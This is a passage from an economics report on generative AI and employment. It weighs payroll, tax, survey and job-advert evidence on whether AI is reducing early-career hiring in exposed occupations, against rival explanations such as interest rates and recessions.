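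The elasticity is usually the least reliable number in the calculation, because past sales are a poor guide to how much legal advice or software people would buy at prices nobody has charged before. It is also higher for a single firm than for the whole market, since a firm that cuts its price can take customers from rivals. A firm might therefore hire more people because of AI while the occupation as a whole shrinks.

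### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes that wages and other input costs stay the same, that AI is free and that customers get the whole saving. The table changes one thing at a time and holds everything else fixed.

| Change to the example | Jobs, elasticity 0.5 | Jobs, elasticity 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −15% | +3% |
| Wages rise by 10% | −17% | −7% |
| AI costs 3% of the old unit cost | −16% | −3% |
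| Employers keep half the saving as profit | −17% | −9% |
| Other inputs also become 10% cheaper | −13% | +13% |
| Extra checking takes back a quarter of the time saved | −11% | +3% |
| Better quality makes customers want 10% more at any price | −6% | +14% |

Small changes can turn the gain in the last column into a loss, while the middle column shows a loss in every row. A forecast of job losses is therefore fairly safe if demand responds weakly to price, but if demand responds strongly, whether jobs increase or decrease depends on details that forecasters seldom know well.

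Wages have barely moved so far. Ivanova (2025), in *Study looking at AI chatbots in 7,000 workplaces finds ‘no significant impact’*, reports that 3% to 7% of Danish workers' productivity gains reached them as higher pay. In the example, productivity rises by 25%, so a 7% share would raise wages by 1.75% and, at an elasticity of 2, shrink the job gain from 3.3% to 1.4%. If workers received the whole saving as higher pay, the price would not fall and employment would drop by 20% whatever the elasticity.

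Employers with fixed budgets, such as government laboratories, don't fit this model well, because they don't sell more when their costs fall.

The formula also assumes that output can grow whenever customers want more. Some tasks are bottlenecks that limit output however fast the rest gets done. For example, a paralegal's faster drafts may pile up waiting for a lawyer's check. Dillon and colleagues found signs of a similar limit in office work. Workers changed things they could change alone, such as how they handled email, but not things they had to agree with colleagues, such as meetings. Copilot users also spent less time on email while answering about as many threads as before, as happens when nobody wants more of the output.

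New tasks have the opposite effect, as long as customers or employers value them. In the extra-checking row, checking saves some jobs at an elasticity of 0.5 because it takes labour. At an elasticity of 2 it makes little difference, because it also keeps the price higher, which limits demand.

Limited adoption is probably the main reason actual effects have been smaller than those in the example. Employers make a large difference to how much workers use the tools. In Denmark, about 41% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them at work, compared with 93% of those whose employers encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training. In the Copilot trial, the average worker with access used it in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another.

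If the time saved is the 2.2% that US workers report, instead of the 20% in the example, employment falls by about 1.5% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by about 0.4% at an elasticity of 2. If employers made the whole 1.5% cut by not hiring young people, the cut would be large enough to produce the early-career gap in the ADP payroll records. This doesn't show that AI caused the gap, because the elasticity is only an illustration and there is no reason to expect young people to bear the entire cut. But a small average saving is not enough to rule AI out as the cause.

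### Why juniors may lose while seniors gain

One reason to expect young workers to bear more of the cut is that they rely more on knowledge that people can write down. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, distinguishes this codified knowledge, such as rules and procedures, from tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people find hard to put into words. A new accountant knows the reporting rules, but an experienced one can also tell when a client's figures look wrong. Language models learn mostly from written material, so we should expect them to be better at codified knowledge.

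The demand model can be applied separately to juniors and seniors. Suppose an employer has 50 juniors and 50 seniors on equal pay. AI halves the time needed for codified tasks, which fill 70% of the juniors' time and 10% of the seniors'. These tasks fill 40% of staff time on average, as before, so the cost per unit of output again falls to 0.88 of its original level. But each unit needs only 65% of the junior hours it did before, and 95% of the senior hours. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, junior jobs fall by 31% and senior jobs rise by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, junior jobs fall by 16% and senior jobs rise by 23%. If seniors earn more than juniors, the cost saving is smaller and the number of jobs is somewhat lower for both groups.

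This pattern resembles the one in the payroll records but seems to conflict with the customer-support study, where novices gained the most from AI. The results may differ depending on whether the AI needs a person to use it. The support assistant only suggested replies, so its knowledge was useless without a human agent. Ide describes earlier theoretical work with the economist Eduard Talamàs in which AI that can't work alone mostly helps the least knowledgeable workers, while autonomous AI mostly helps the most knowledgeable, who can direct it. If that is right, the arrival of AI agents should shift the benefits from juniors to seniors, and evidence from assistants like the one in the support study will make juniors' prospects look better than they are.

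Seniors' jobs may not be safe for long either, because tacit knowledge can be codified. The support assistant's makers, for example, trained it to pick up habits that the best agents had never written down. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models this process, starting in 2022 with a junior who can do the codified half of the work. By 2035, a junior with AI can do 57% of the work, or 70% at a firm that also records how its own seniors work. The added tasks used to require a senior. These projections rest on assumed numbers, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. Experience protects senior workers only while the tasks that need it stay uncodified. One employer can't prevent those tasks from being codified, because AI companies also learn from how other firms do the work.

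### Who trains the next seniors

If employers stop hiring juniors, they may later run short of seniors. Firms have little reason to pay for general training, because a rival can hire the worker once it's complete. The economist Gary Becker identified this problem, and Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that professional firms get around it by having juniors do routine work that clients pay for while they learn. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If AI does the review, that work no longer funds the associate's training.

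Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when this bargain survives. AI raises the floor, which is what juniors must be able to produce to be useful to the firm, because they now have to do better than AI alone. It may also raise the ceiling, which is what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help. If the ceiling is more than *e* (about 2.718) times the floor, training is certain to remain at least as profitable as it was before AI.

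A simplified version of the calculation shows where *e* comes from. The senior keeps everything the junior produces during training. The junior can leave at any time with the skills they have, so they stay only if those skills grow fast enough to make up for the pay they are giving up. At an interest rate of 10%, the junior's output has to grow by 10% a year. The senior also discounts future income at 10%, which cancels out this growth, so each year of training is worth the junior's starting output in today's money. The senior's total gain is the starting output multiplied by the number of years.

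Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces $300,000 of work a year. A junior who starts with more skill brings in more each year but finishes training sooner. The senior receives the most, about $1.1 million in total, if the junior starts at $300,000 ÷ *e*, or about $110,000 a year, and trains for ten years. AI that can produce $100,000 of work a year alone changes nothing, because the junior already starts above that. If AI can produce $150,000, the junior has to start there, training lasts about seven years and the total falls to $1.04 million. At $250,000, training lasts less than two years and the total is about $460,000, which may no longer cover the senior's time. If AI also raised the trained lawyer's output to $750,000, that would again be three times what AI produces alone, and training the junior would be worth the senior's time.

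So the question for an employer is whether AI is raising the floor or the ceiling faster. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes possible remedies if the floor is rising faster. Trainees could agree to lower pay after their training, governments could subsidise places at taxpayers' expense, or universities could bring students to a higher level before they start work.

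In Ide's model, AI can harm junior training without reducing the number of junior jobs, so headcounts alone would not reveal the harm. Juniors learn by working beside an expert and end up about as skilled as that person. Suppose a leading expert needs ten juniors, and AI reduces that to six. The other four find work with a weaker expert and learn less. Output rises at once, but over time fewer people reach the top level and growth can slow. If AI also frees enough of the leading expert's time for her to run two projects instead of one, she takes on twelve juniors and skills spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the first case better, though he has only anecdotes about where displaced graduates end up.

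The main reply to these worries is that workers can also learn from AI. In the customer-support study, new agents with the assistant learned in two months what had taken others most of a year. Some of this learning seems to have lasted. When technical faults shut the assistant down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely showed this gain, but those who had mostly ignored them did not.

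The evidence from these outages is weak. Agents appeared to be 15% to 25% faster during outages, but only 10% to 15% faster when the assistant was working. They are unlikely to have done better without help, so the chats during outages were probably not typical. In contrast, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in the experiment *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, found that AI narrowed the performance gap between people with more and less education, but a gap remained when participants did a later exercise without it. Both results could be right, because an experiment gives people much less time to learn than months in a job.

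Even if AI teaches juniors well, it may teach them the wrong things for their careers. The support agents were learning to do what the assistant could already do. That makes them more productive today, but by Garicano and Rayo's reasoning, a junior's value to an employer lies in what the junior can do that AI can't. *The Capability Transfer* includes a scenario in which a firm takes a fifth of the work that AI can't do and has juniors attempt it without help. By 2035 the juniors' skill is 0.48 on the model's scale instead of 0.39, but the firm accepts a quality shortfall on 4% of its work every year.

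## What payroll records, surveys and job adverts show

If AI takes over codified tasks, as in the example with 50 juniors and 50 seniors, junior jobs in exposed occupations should shrink while senior jobs hold up. Several research teams have looked for this pattern in employment records, and most make the same comparison.

They rank occupations by an exposure score and split the ranking into fifths. Then they divide each group's employment in every month by its employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so that every group starts at 1 and groups of very different sizes can be compared. A group that goes from 2,000 workers to 1,780 ends at 0.89, and one that goes from 50,000 to 55,000 ends at 1.10.

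They do this separately for each age group. Comparing young workers in exposed occupations with young workers elsewhere removes the effect of anything that affected all young people equally, such as a smaller generation. Comparing them with older workers in the same occupations removes the effect of anything that affected all ages there, such as a slump in orders for software. The remaining difference reflects whatever affected young people in exposed occupations in particular, which could be AI or something else. If older workers also lost jobs to AI, comparing young workers with them would hide part of AI's effect.

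The gap can also overstate job losses. Suppose 100 graduates a year start in exposed occupations and 100 in others. If AI leads five of the first group to take jobs in the second instead, the exposed group falls to 95 and the other rises to 105. The kept-pace gap is then 9.5%, although nobody is out of work.

### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known study of this kind, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses ADP's payroll records and was last revised in August 2026. Their main panel follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. A second panel goes back to January 2018 to cover the period before the pandemic. They rank occupations by the middle score of Eloundou and colleagues, using GPT-4's ratings. ADP has no job title for about 30% of the workers. Where possible, the researchers use the worker's last known occupation instead, and they report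 that this hardly changes the results.

Across all ages, they found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Both figures are probably too high for the wider economy, because the sample includes only firms that stayed in business, which tend to grow faster than the rest.

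Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed fifths was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Subtracting the two growth rates instead gives a gap of 21 percentage points.

The net loss of early-career jobs is about 2%, far smaller than either number. In November 2022, the two most exposed fifths of occupations held about 57% of the early-career jobs in the sample. For every 100 early-career jobs at that time, there were 98 by June 2026, because jobs in those occupations fell from 57 to 51 while jobs elsewhere rose from 43 to 47. This is still a poor result, because every older age group grew over the same period, by as much as 11% for workers aged 35 to 40.

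The gap shrinks quickly with age. Between the most and least exposed fifths, it was 18 percentage points at ages 22 to 25, 5 points at ages 26 to 30, and 3 points or less in either direction for every older group. Only the gap for the youngest group was statistically distinguishable from zero. The pattern holds across many occupations. Early-career employment rose in about 60% of the least exposed occupations and about 30% of the most exposed ones. The decline was steeper for young women than for young men. Early-career employment in the most exposed fifth fell by about 21% in the West and about 7% in the South.

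The headline figure has changed between versions, partly because the gap widened and partly because the researchers changed how they measure it. Earlier versions reported 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025, using a regression that compared exposed and less exposed workers within the same firm in the same month. If a software company cut its young staff by a fifth in every occupation, the regression would not pick up the cut, because it affected both groups equally. The simple kept-pace gap would include it, because software companies employ mostly exposed workers. That simple gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% eleven months later, so comparing the earlier 13% with 19% overstates the growth.

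The kept-pace gap needs no modelling choices, but it includes the effects of every setback at the kinds of firm that hire exposed graduates. The within-firm estimate removes those effects, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say it has become more sensitive to modelling choices since they improved their data processing. A forecaster tracking the gap should pick one measure and keep to it.

### Hiring, automation and pay

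The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Since 2022 both hiring and separation rates have fallen at all ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, but the hiring rates of the two groups moved apart. Mass dismissals would have produced a smaller drop in separations in the exposed occupations. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of Californian unemployment claims by Hyman and others that found signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

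How people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Using Anthropic's logs, Brynjolfsson and colleagues treated tasks that people hand over to Claude as a sign that AI is a substitute in an occupation, and tasks that people work on with Claude as a sign that it is a complement. Where hand-over use was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance of an occupation from the average), early-career employment grew by about 10 percentage points less. The gap was 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and 1 or 2 points for everyone older. Complementary use went with employment about 2 points higher among workers over 40 and had no clear link to employment among the young.

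This is the study's most direct evidence about how AI might be causing the gap, since few other explanations predict a link with how people use Claude. It is still indirect, because Claude itself sorted the uses into hand-over and joint work, and the people in the logs may not work in the occupations whose tasks they bring to it.

The researchers also tested the idea that AI replaces codified knowledge and complements tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal education, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that require long practice on the job. The first result was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it may reflect a pattern among graduates in general. The second result remained significant after the same adjustment.

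Base pay has barely responded to AI. Among young new hires, the researchers found no obvious link between exposure and starting pay, although we might expect starting salaries to fall if employers wanted fewer young programmers or analysts. Employers rarely cut salaries, so in the short run they may make fewer offers instead. People of all ages who stayed with the same employer had slower pay growth in exposed jobs, but the differences were small compared with the gap in employment. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commission and shares, which are largest in the high-income occupations most exposed to AI.

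### Does the gap exist outside ADP's clients?

ADP's payroll panel has a disproportionate share of large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, and its workers are in more exposed occupations than the national average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey whose latest data at the time were for 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, early-career employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the payroll data. The survey showed a gap of only 2 points, which could easily be zero.

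The two sources agree closely in the industries that employ most knowledge workers. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 points in the survey, though the survey's margin of error ran from 7 points to 35. Nearly all the disagreement is in education, health care and public administration, where exposed young workers fell behind by 7 points in the payroll data but moved ahead by 25 points in the survey. Part of this disagreement may be an artefact, because the Census Bureau revised its population estimates for 2024, mainly to count immigration better, which changed the weight of some groups in the survey. The payroll gap looks like a fair description of what happened in software, law, marketing and finance, but for schools, hospitals and public agencies these sources leave even the direction unclear.

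Tax records offer a second check that does not depend on ADP. State agencies pass employers' quarterly wage filings to the Census Bureau, which links workers to employers (Equitable Growth, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, 2026). The linked data include workers' ages but not their occupations, so researchers have to group workers by industry. This counts a law firm's receptionist as working in an exposed industry, but not a programmer at a supermarket chain.

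*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses these records to compare workers aged 22 to 24 across combinations of industry and state, such as legal services in Ohio. After statistical adjustment, early-career employment fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but stayed stable in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring, and the pattern appears in most sectors. Young workers' earnings also grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries. Hiring began to drop immediately after the release, which is surprisingly early for an effect of AI, since few employers could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within weeks.

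Tucker also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the number of hires may still have been lower, because the rate is hires divided by employment, and employment had shrunk. If an industry with 1,000 young workers hires 100 a quarter, its rate is 10%. If it later has 880 young workers and hires 88, its rate is 10% again, but it hires 12 fewer people a quarter. A normal hiring rate can therefore mean only that headcount has stopped falling, and it doesn't guarantee even that. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used later releases of the same records. After subtracting the change for workers aged 35 to 44, they found that young workers in exposed industries were on average about 7% behind from early 2023 to mid-2025 and 14% behind in the second half of 2025.

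### The same gap after earlier recessions

A gap like this is less unusual than it looks. Meng and Chen applied today's exposure ranking to the years around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI, using the 21 states with records for the whole period. The first three columns of the table show their results from the tax records. The last column shows their results from the official household survey, where they could sort people by occupation and compared ages 22 to 25 with ages 30 to 49. "Exposed" means the most exposed fifth, and "other" means everyone else.

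| Change in employment | 2000 to 2004 | 2007 to 2011 | 2022 to 2025 | Household survey, 2022 to 2025–26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young, exposed | −10% | −23% | −13% | 0% |
| Young, other | +6% | −9% | +9% | +8% |
| Older, exposed | −7% | −7% | +2% | +9% |
| Older, other | −6% | −10% | +7% | +4% |
| Young exposed workers' shortfall, net of older workers | −15% | −18% | −16% | −12% |

The bottom row combines the other four. In the last column, young workers' employment in exposed occupations ended at 1.00 ÷ 1.08, or 0.926, of the level it would have reached had it kept pace with other young workers' employment. Older workers' employment grew more in exposed occupations than in others, and the same ratio for them is 1.09 ÷ 1.04, or 1.048. Dividing 0.926 by 1.048 gives 0.88, a shortfall of 12%.

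The shortfall in the tax records was about as large after the two earlier recessions as it is now. Young people in these industries seem to suffer whenever employers cut back, probably because it is easier not to replace someone who leaves than to dismiss an experienced colleague. A shortfall of 16% therefore doesn't show that AI is the cause.

In the recent period, unlike the two earlier ones, the US economy was not in recession, and employment among older workers in exposed industries held roughly steady instead of falling. Meng and Chen measured the same gap in 30 three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2008–09 recession. Nearly all the results fell between an 8% shortfall and a 9% lead, so the 16% gap is well outside the normal range for years without a downturn.

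Finally, they shuffled the exposure scores at random among industries to see how often a gap as large as the real one appeared. It appeared in only about 2 of every 1,000 shuffles. When they shuffled scores only within broad sectors, so that one finance industry could swap only with another, it appeared in about 120 of every 1,000. The gap may therefore come from something that happened to whole sectors, such as information and finance, rather than from exposure itself.

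Meng and Chen also explain that whether researchers attribute the gap to fewer hires or more separations depends partly on how they treat very short jobs. Jobs that start and end within one quarter add to both hires and separations but don't change headcount at the end of the quarter. Separations account for about four fifths of young workers' relative loss if these jobs are counted, while weaker hiring accounts for about three fifths if they are left out. The total loss is the same either way.

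### Graduates' unemployment has not jumped

The household survey also measures unemployment, but the effect on unemployment is hard to find. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. They chose June, July and August 2026 because new graduates look for work in those months, and because 2026 might be the first year employers used AI widely enough for an effect to show. Some business leaders had expected an effect. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had worried about the highest graduate unemployment in years.

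Young graduates' unemployment rate is usually nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so comparing August with March would show a jump every year. Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the four previous summers and found no spike. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly faster than among older graduates or among young people without a degree. They also counted the "sidelined unemployed", graduates who wanted a job but had not looked for one recently. Including this group raises the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. When they split occupations by AI exposure and by how easily people can do the work from home, they found some evidence of a link with remote work.

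The comparison with people without degrees makes the result a little stronger, because graduates were already losing their advantage before ChatGPT. Cline and Kaymak found that the unemployment gap between young college and high school graduates was the narrowest since the late 1970s, mainly because college graduates' chances of finding a job had been falling for decades (Cleveland Fed study, summarised by the education policy group All4Ed, 2026). If that trend continued, graduates should have lost more ground in 2026 even without AI, but Fairlie and Wu found no significant change.

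This result and the payroll gap can both be right, because the studies measure different things. The payroll gap is about which occupations young people work in. A graduate who wanted to be a junior analyst but became an office manager at a building firm lowers employment in exposed occupations without being unemployed. Meng and Chen found both patterns in one survey. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was 12% behind after the subtraction for older workers, but the corresponding unemployment gap was about 0.1 percentage points. The share of all 22-to-25-year-olds with a job hardly moved, from 72.3% in 2022 to 72.0% in the latest period.

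The studies also cover different groups. Fairlie and Wu studied all recent graduates, including nurses and teachers, while the payroll study compared more and less exposed occupations among people who already had jobs. The comparison periods may matter even more. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the summers of 2022 to 2025, and the payroll gap had already reached 15% by July 2025. If AI did most of its harm before 2026, their baseline includes part of that harm, and a comparison with 2022 alone might look worse. They used several years because the pandemic makes any single year an unreliable baseline.

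The household survey is also limited by its sample size. Meng and Chen estimate that in the first two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 11% or more. They found a gap of 2% in that period, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. From July 2025 to September 2026 the gap was 12%, but it falls to 2% when each combination of occupation and state counts equally, so that a rare occupation in Wyoming has as much influence as all the programmers in California. The survey suggests a gap, but on its own it would not convince a sceptic.

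Other researchers who used household data found small effects or attributed them to several causes. According to State of AI, a website that summarises research, Anthropic's study found that the rate at which young workers start jobs in exposed occupations fell by half a percentage point after ChatGPT's release, a 14% drop from about 3.6%. Anthropic called the result "barely statistically significant". Rodgers and Kassens found a larger role for AI, attributing about a third of the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills, as the trade news site CIO Dive reports. Their measure instead concerns employers who want skills that young applicants lack, so it would show an effect even if AI had replaced nobody.

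Rodgers and Kassens describe the economy as "low-hire, low-fire", meaning that employers keep their staff but recruit few others. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) identifies low hiring as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties and finds no large AI-related job losses in high-tech industries. Those industries employ only about one in ten workers with a degree, so even a severe slump there would leave most graduates' prospects unchanged.

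### The missing white-collar jobs

Another approach is to estimate how many jobs there would be if an old trend had continued. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit group RAISE US, does this for white-collar work in the United States. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the result. The country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have if growth had followed its path from 2005 to 2019. Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

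So about half of the missing jobs existed in April 2023 and have since gone. The other 800,000 never existed, and their number depends on how the trend line is drawn. If the trend should have been 0.2 percentage points a year lower, because the population is ageing, for example, the line would now be about 1.4% lower, seven years after 2019. That would remove roughly 470,000 jobs, or almost a third of the shortfall. The trend would have to be about 0.65 points a year lower to remove the whole shortfall.

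The estimate also doesn't show the cause. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible explanations, and the boom matters a great deal here because April 2023 came right after it. RAISE US received some of its first grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft, according to UPCEA, an association for online and continuing education. It isn't obvious whether that funding would push the estimate up or down.

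The count of 700,000 lost jobs starts from a different month than the payroll study, which found that employment grew by 4% even in the most exposed occupations. It also covers a different group of workers, since many white-collar jobs are only moderately exposed. Part of the difference between the two results probably also comes from ADP's panel, which includes only surviving firms. The payroll study is a poor source for forecasting a level, such as the total number of office jobs next year, but it is much better at showing which groups are falling behind.

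### Job adverts

Researchers have used job adverts to study how many openings there are for beginners and what those jobs involve. Studies of the number of openings give conflicting results. Revelio Labs' *AI drives a wedge between junior and senior hiring* (2025), published by a company that sells workforce data, found that where AI exposure was 10 percentage points higher, demand for entry-level staff was 11% lower and demand for more senior staff was 7% higher. Burning Glass and RAISE US found a weaker version of the same pattern. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the wider economy it hardly changed.

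Researchers at the New York Fed, by contrast, found that junior and senior hiring in highly exposed occupations had moved "broadly in parallel", according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. That would fit a general slump in office hiring better than a loss of junior tasks to AI. The studies may disagree partly because each team has its own way of deciding which adverts are for beginners. That is a reason to trust payroll records over adverts on this point, since they include people's ages. Adverts may also have become a worse guide since ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Wiles and Horton, who found that AI leads employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling.

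Adverts are better evidence about the content of jobs. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, sampled 9.4 million of more than 188 million US adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. They had a language model list the tasks in each advert and judge whether current AI tools could greatly reduce the time each task takes. Each advert therefore has its own exposure score, whereas most other researchers give a whole occupation one fixed score. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

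The average AI exposure of advertised jobs can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they rewrite the jobs they still advertise. Suppose half of all adverts are for analysts, with 60% of their tasks exposed, and half are for site managers, with 20% exposed. The average is 40%. Later, only 40% of adverts are for analysts, and employers have changed the analyst's job so that 50% of its tasks are exposed. The average is now 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20, or 32%, a fall of 8 points. The shift in hiring alone would have lowered it by 4 points, and the rewriting alone by 5. Together these come to 1 point more than the actual fall because the rewritten job now makes up a smaller share of adverts.

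Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of the fall in exposure since the third quarter of 2023 to shifts in hiring, 39% to rewritten jobs, and the rest to the interaction of the two. Shifts in hiring account for 71% of the fall for senior jobs, while both changes matter for junior jobs.

Changes to the work within a job affect how we interpret the other evidence in this section, because nearly every employment study sorts occupations by one fixed exposure score. An occupation stays in the "most exposed" fifth even if employers have moved its exposed tasks to AI and hired people for the rest. A junior analyst's job, for example, may stay on the payroll but involve different work. The shift in hiring may not be a response to AI, however. Technology companies advertised heavily in 2021 and early 2022 and then cut back, which would produce a similar rise and fall in average exposure.

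### Evidence from other countries

If AI caused the gap, a similar gap should appear in other countries that use the same tools, even though their hiring and dismissal laws differ. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, other researchers have found similar negative effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the US and the UK.

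The evidence from continental Europe, which Meng and Chen summarise, is less clear. In France, Palladino and others found fewer new permanent contracts for young workers in highly exposed jobs, but also fewer terminations. Fewer terminations offset some of the fall in hiring, so a French study of adverts or hires alone would overstate job losses. Lodefalk and others point out that Swedish law favours employees with longer service when a firm cuts jobs. Young staff there will go first whatever the reason for the cuts, so a gap between age groups is weak evidence of AI's effect. Using Danish workplace records, Humlum and Vestergaard found no early-career decline linked to chatbot adoption.

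Seniority rules may play some part in the US as well. Meng and Chen found a larger shortfall for young workers where union membership was above the median, as we would expect if established staff have more protection there. But they found no difference between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions, and they ran both tests after seeing their main results. The link with unions could easily be due to the kinds of industries that are unionized.

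## Telling AI's effect apart from other causes

Seniority rules and recessions can open an employment gap between young and older workers even without AI, and several other shocks hit knowledge work around the time ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022. Technology companies were ending a hiring boom, and many office workers had recently started working from home. Any of these changes could have hurt young workers in the same occupations that AI might affect.

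Researchers usually test a rival explanation by controlling for it. To control for interest rates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into fifths by how strongly their employment had responded to past rate changes. They in effect compared AI-exposed occupations with less exposed ones from the same fifth. If rates caused the employment gap between the two groups, it should shrink in this comparison.

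The table shows their results for workers aged 22 to 25. The gap is the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026. A negative number means the most exposed occupations grew faster.

| Controls | Gap, firms followed since 2018 | 95% range | Gap, firms followed since 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.9 | 11 to 25 | 19.3 |
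| Interest rates | 17.8 | 10 to 26 | 17.4 |
| Remote work, measured from job adverts | 15.2 | 6 to 24 | 18.5 |
| Remote work, judged from the type of job | 17.3 | 9 to 25 | 17.1 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | −1 to 19 | 5.9 |
| Interest rates, graduates and remote work (adverts) together | 8.0 | −3 to 19 | 5.1 |

With all the controls, the gap shrinks to 8 points and is no longer statistically significant. The data are consistent with both no gap and the original 18 points, so the last row is not evidence that AI had no effect.

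### Interest rates and the decline before ChatGPT

Higher interest rates are another possible cause of the fall in hiring in occupations exposed to AI. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found that job adverts for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as rates began to rise, and fell for the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with fewer than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Firms in these industries are sensitive to the cost of capital, so higher rates could have led them to stop hiring.

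They also argue that employers could not have reacted to ChatGPT so quickly. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not let companies build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March 2023, and it released a business version with privacy guarantees that August. Both economists work for Google, which has a commercial interest in the answer, but researchers at the New York Fed also found a change that began before ChatGPT. Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, compared job adverts for occupations more and less exposed to AI. Their post on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, shows a gap that began before 2022, did not clearly change course after ChatGPT and stabilised after 2023.

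In the table, controlling for interest rates leaves the gap at 18 points, but this test is weak. The measure of rate sensitivity comes from employment data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make or build things. By this measure, AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive than others, because jobs such as construction rank highest. Software start-ups that rely on investors' money may have suffered in 2022 in ways the older data don't capture.

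Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, reached a different result using unemployment benefit claims. They estimated the risk of claiming benefits in each of 22 broad groups of occupations, month by month from January 2015 to October 2025. Groups exposed to AI, such as computing, normally have a much lower risk than groups such as construction. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and had disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. ChatGPT's launch seemed to have a large effect when the researchers left interest rates out, but it explained almost nothing more once they let the advantage vary with the Fed's rate.

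The two results are about different people. Benefit claims come from workers of all ages who have lost a job, and exclude graduates who never found one. Interest rates might therefore explain why experienced office workers became more likely to lose their jobs, but not why employers hired fewer young workers. Frank and colleagues partly addressed this by also studying 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and this difference also appeared before ChatGPT's launch.

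Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accepted part of the criticism in their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). When they compared exposed and less exposed young workers within the same firm, the decline became significant only in 2024. They concluded that other factors had caused at least part of the earlier decline.

AI could have affected hiring early if employers cut back in advance, expecting AI to do the work later. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and mid-2023. But Frank and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which employers saw evidence of what AI could do. The employers raised their estimates of how much white-collar work AI could automate, but did not change their hiring plans.

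A single fall in hiring can keep shrinking the early-career group for four years, as it did at the employer that halved its recruitment. This weakens Brynjolfsson and colleagues' best argument against interest rates as the cause, which is that the employment gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. If the hiring gap stopped growing after 2023, as job adverts suggest, the employment gap could keep widening until about 2027 without any new cause. Widening after that would be much stronger evidence of a continuing effect, from AI or something else.

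### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

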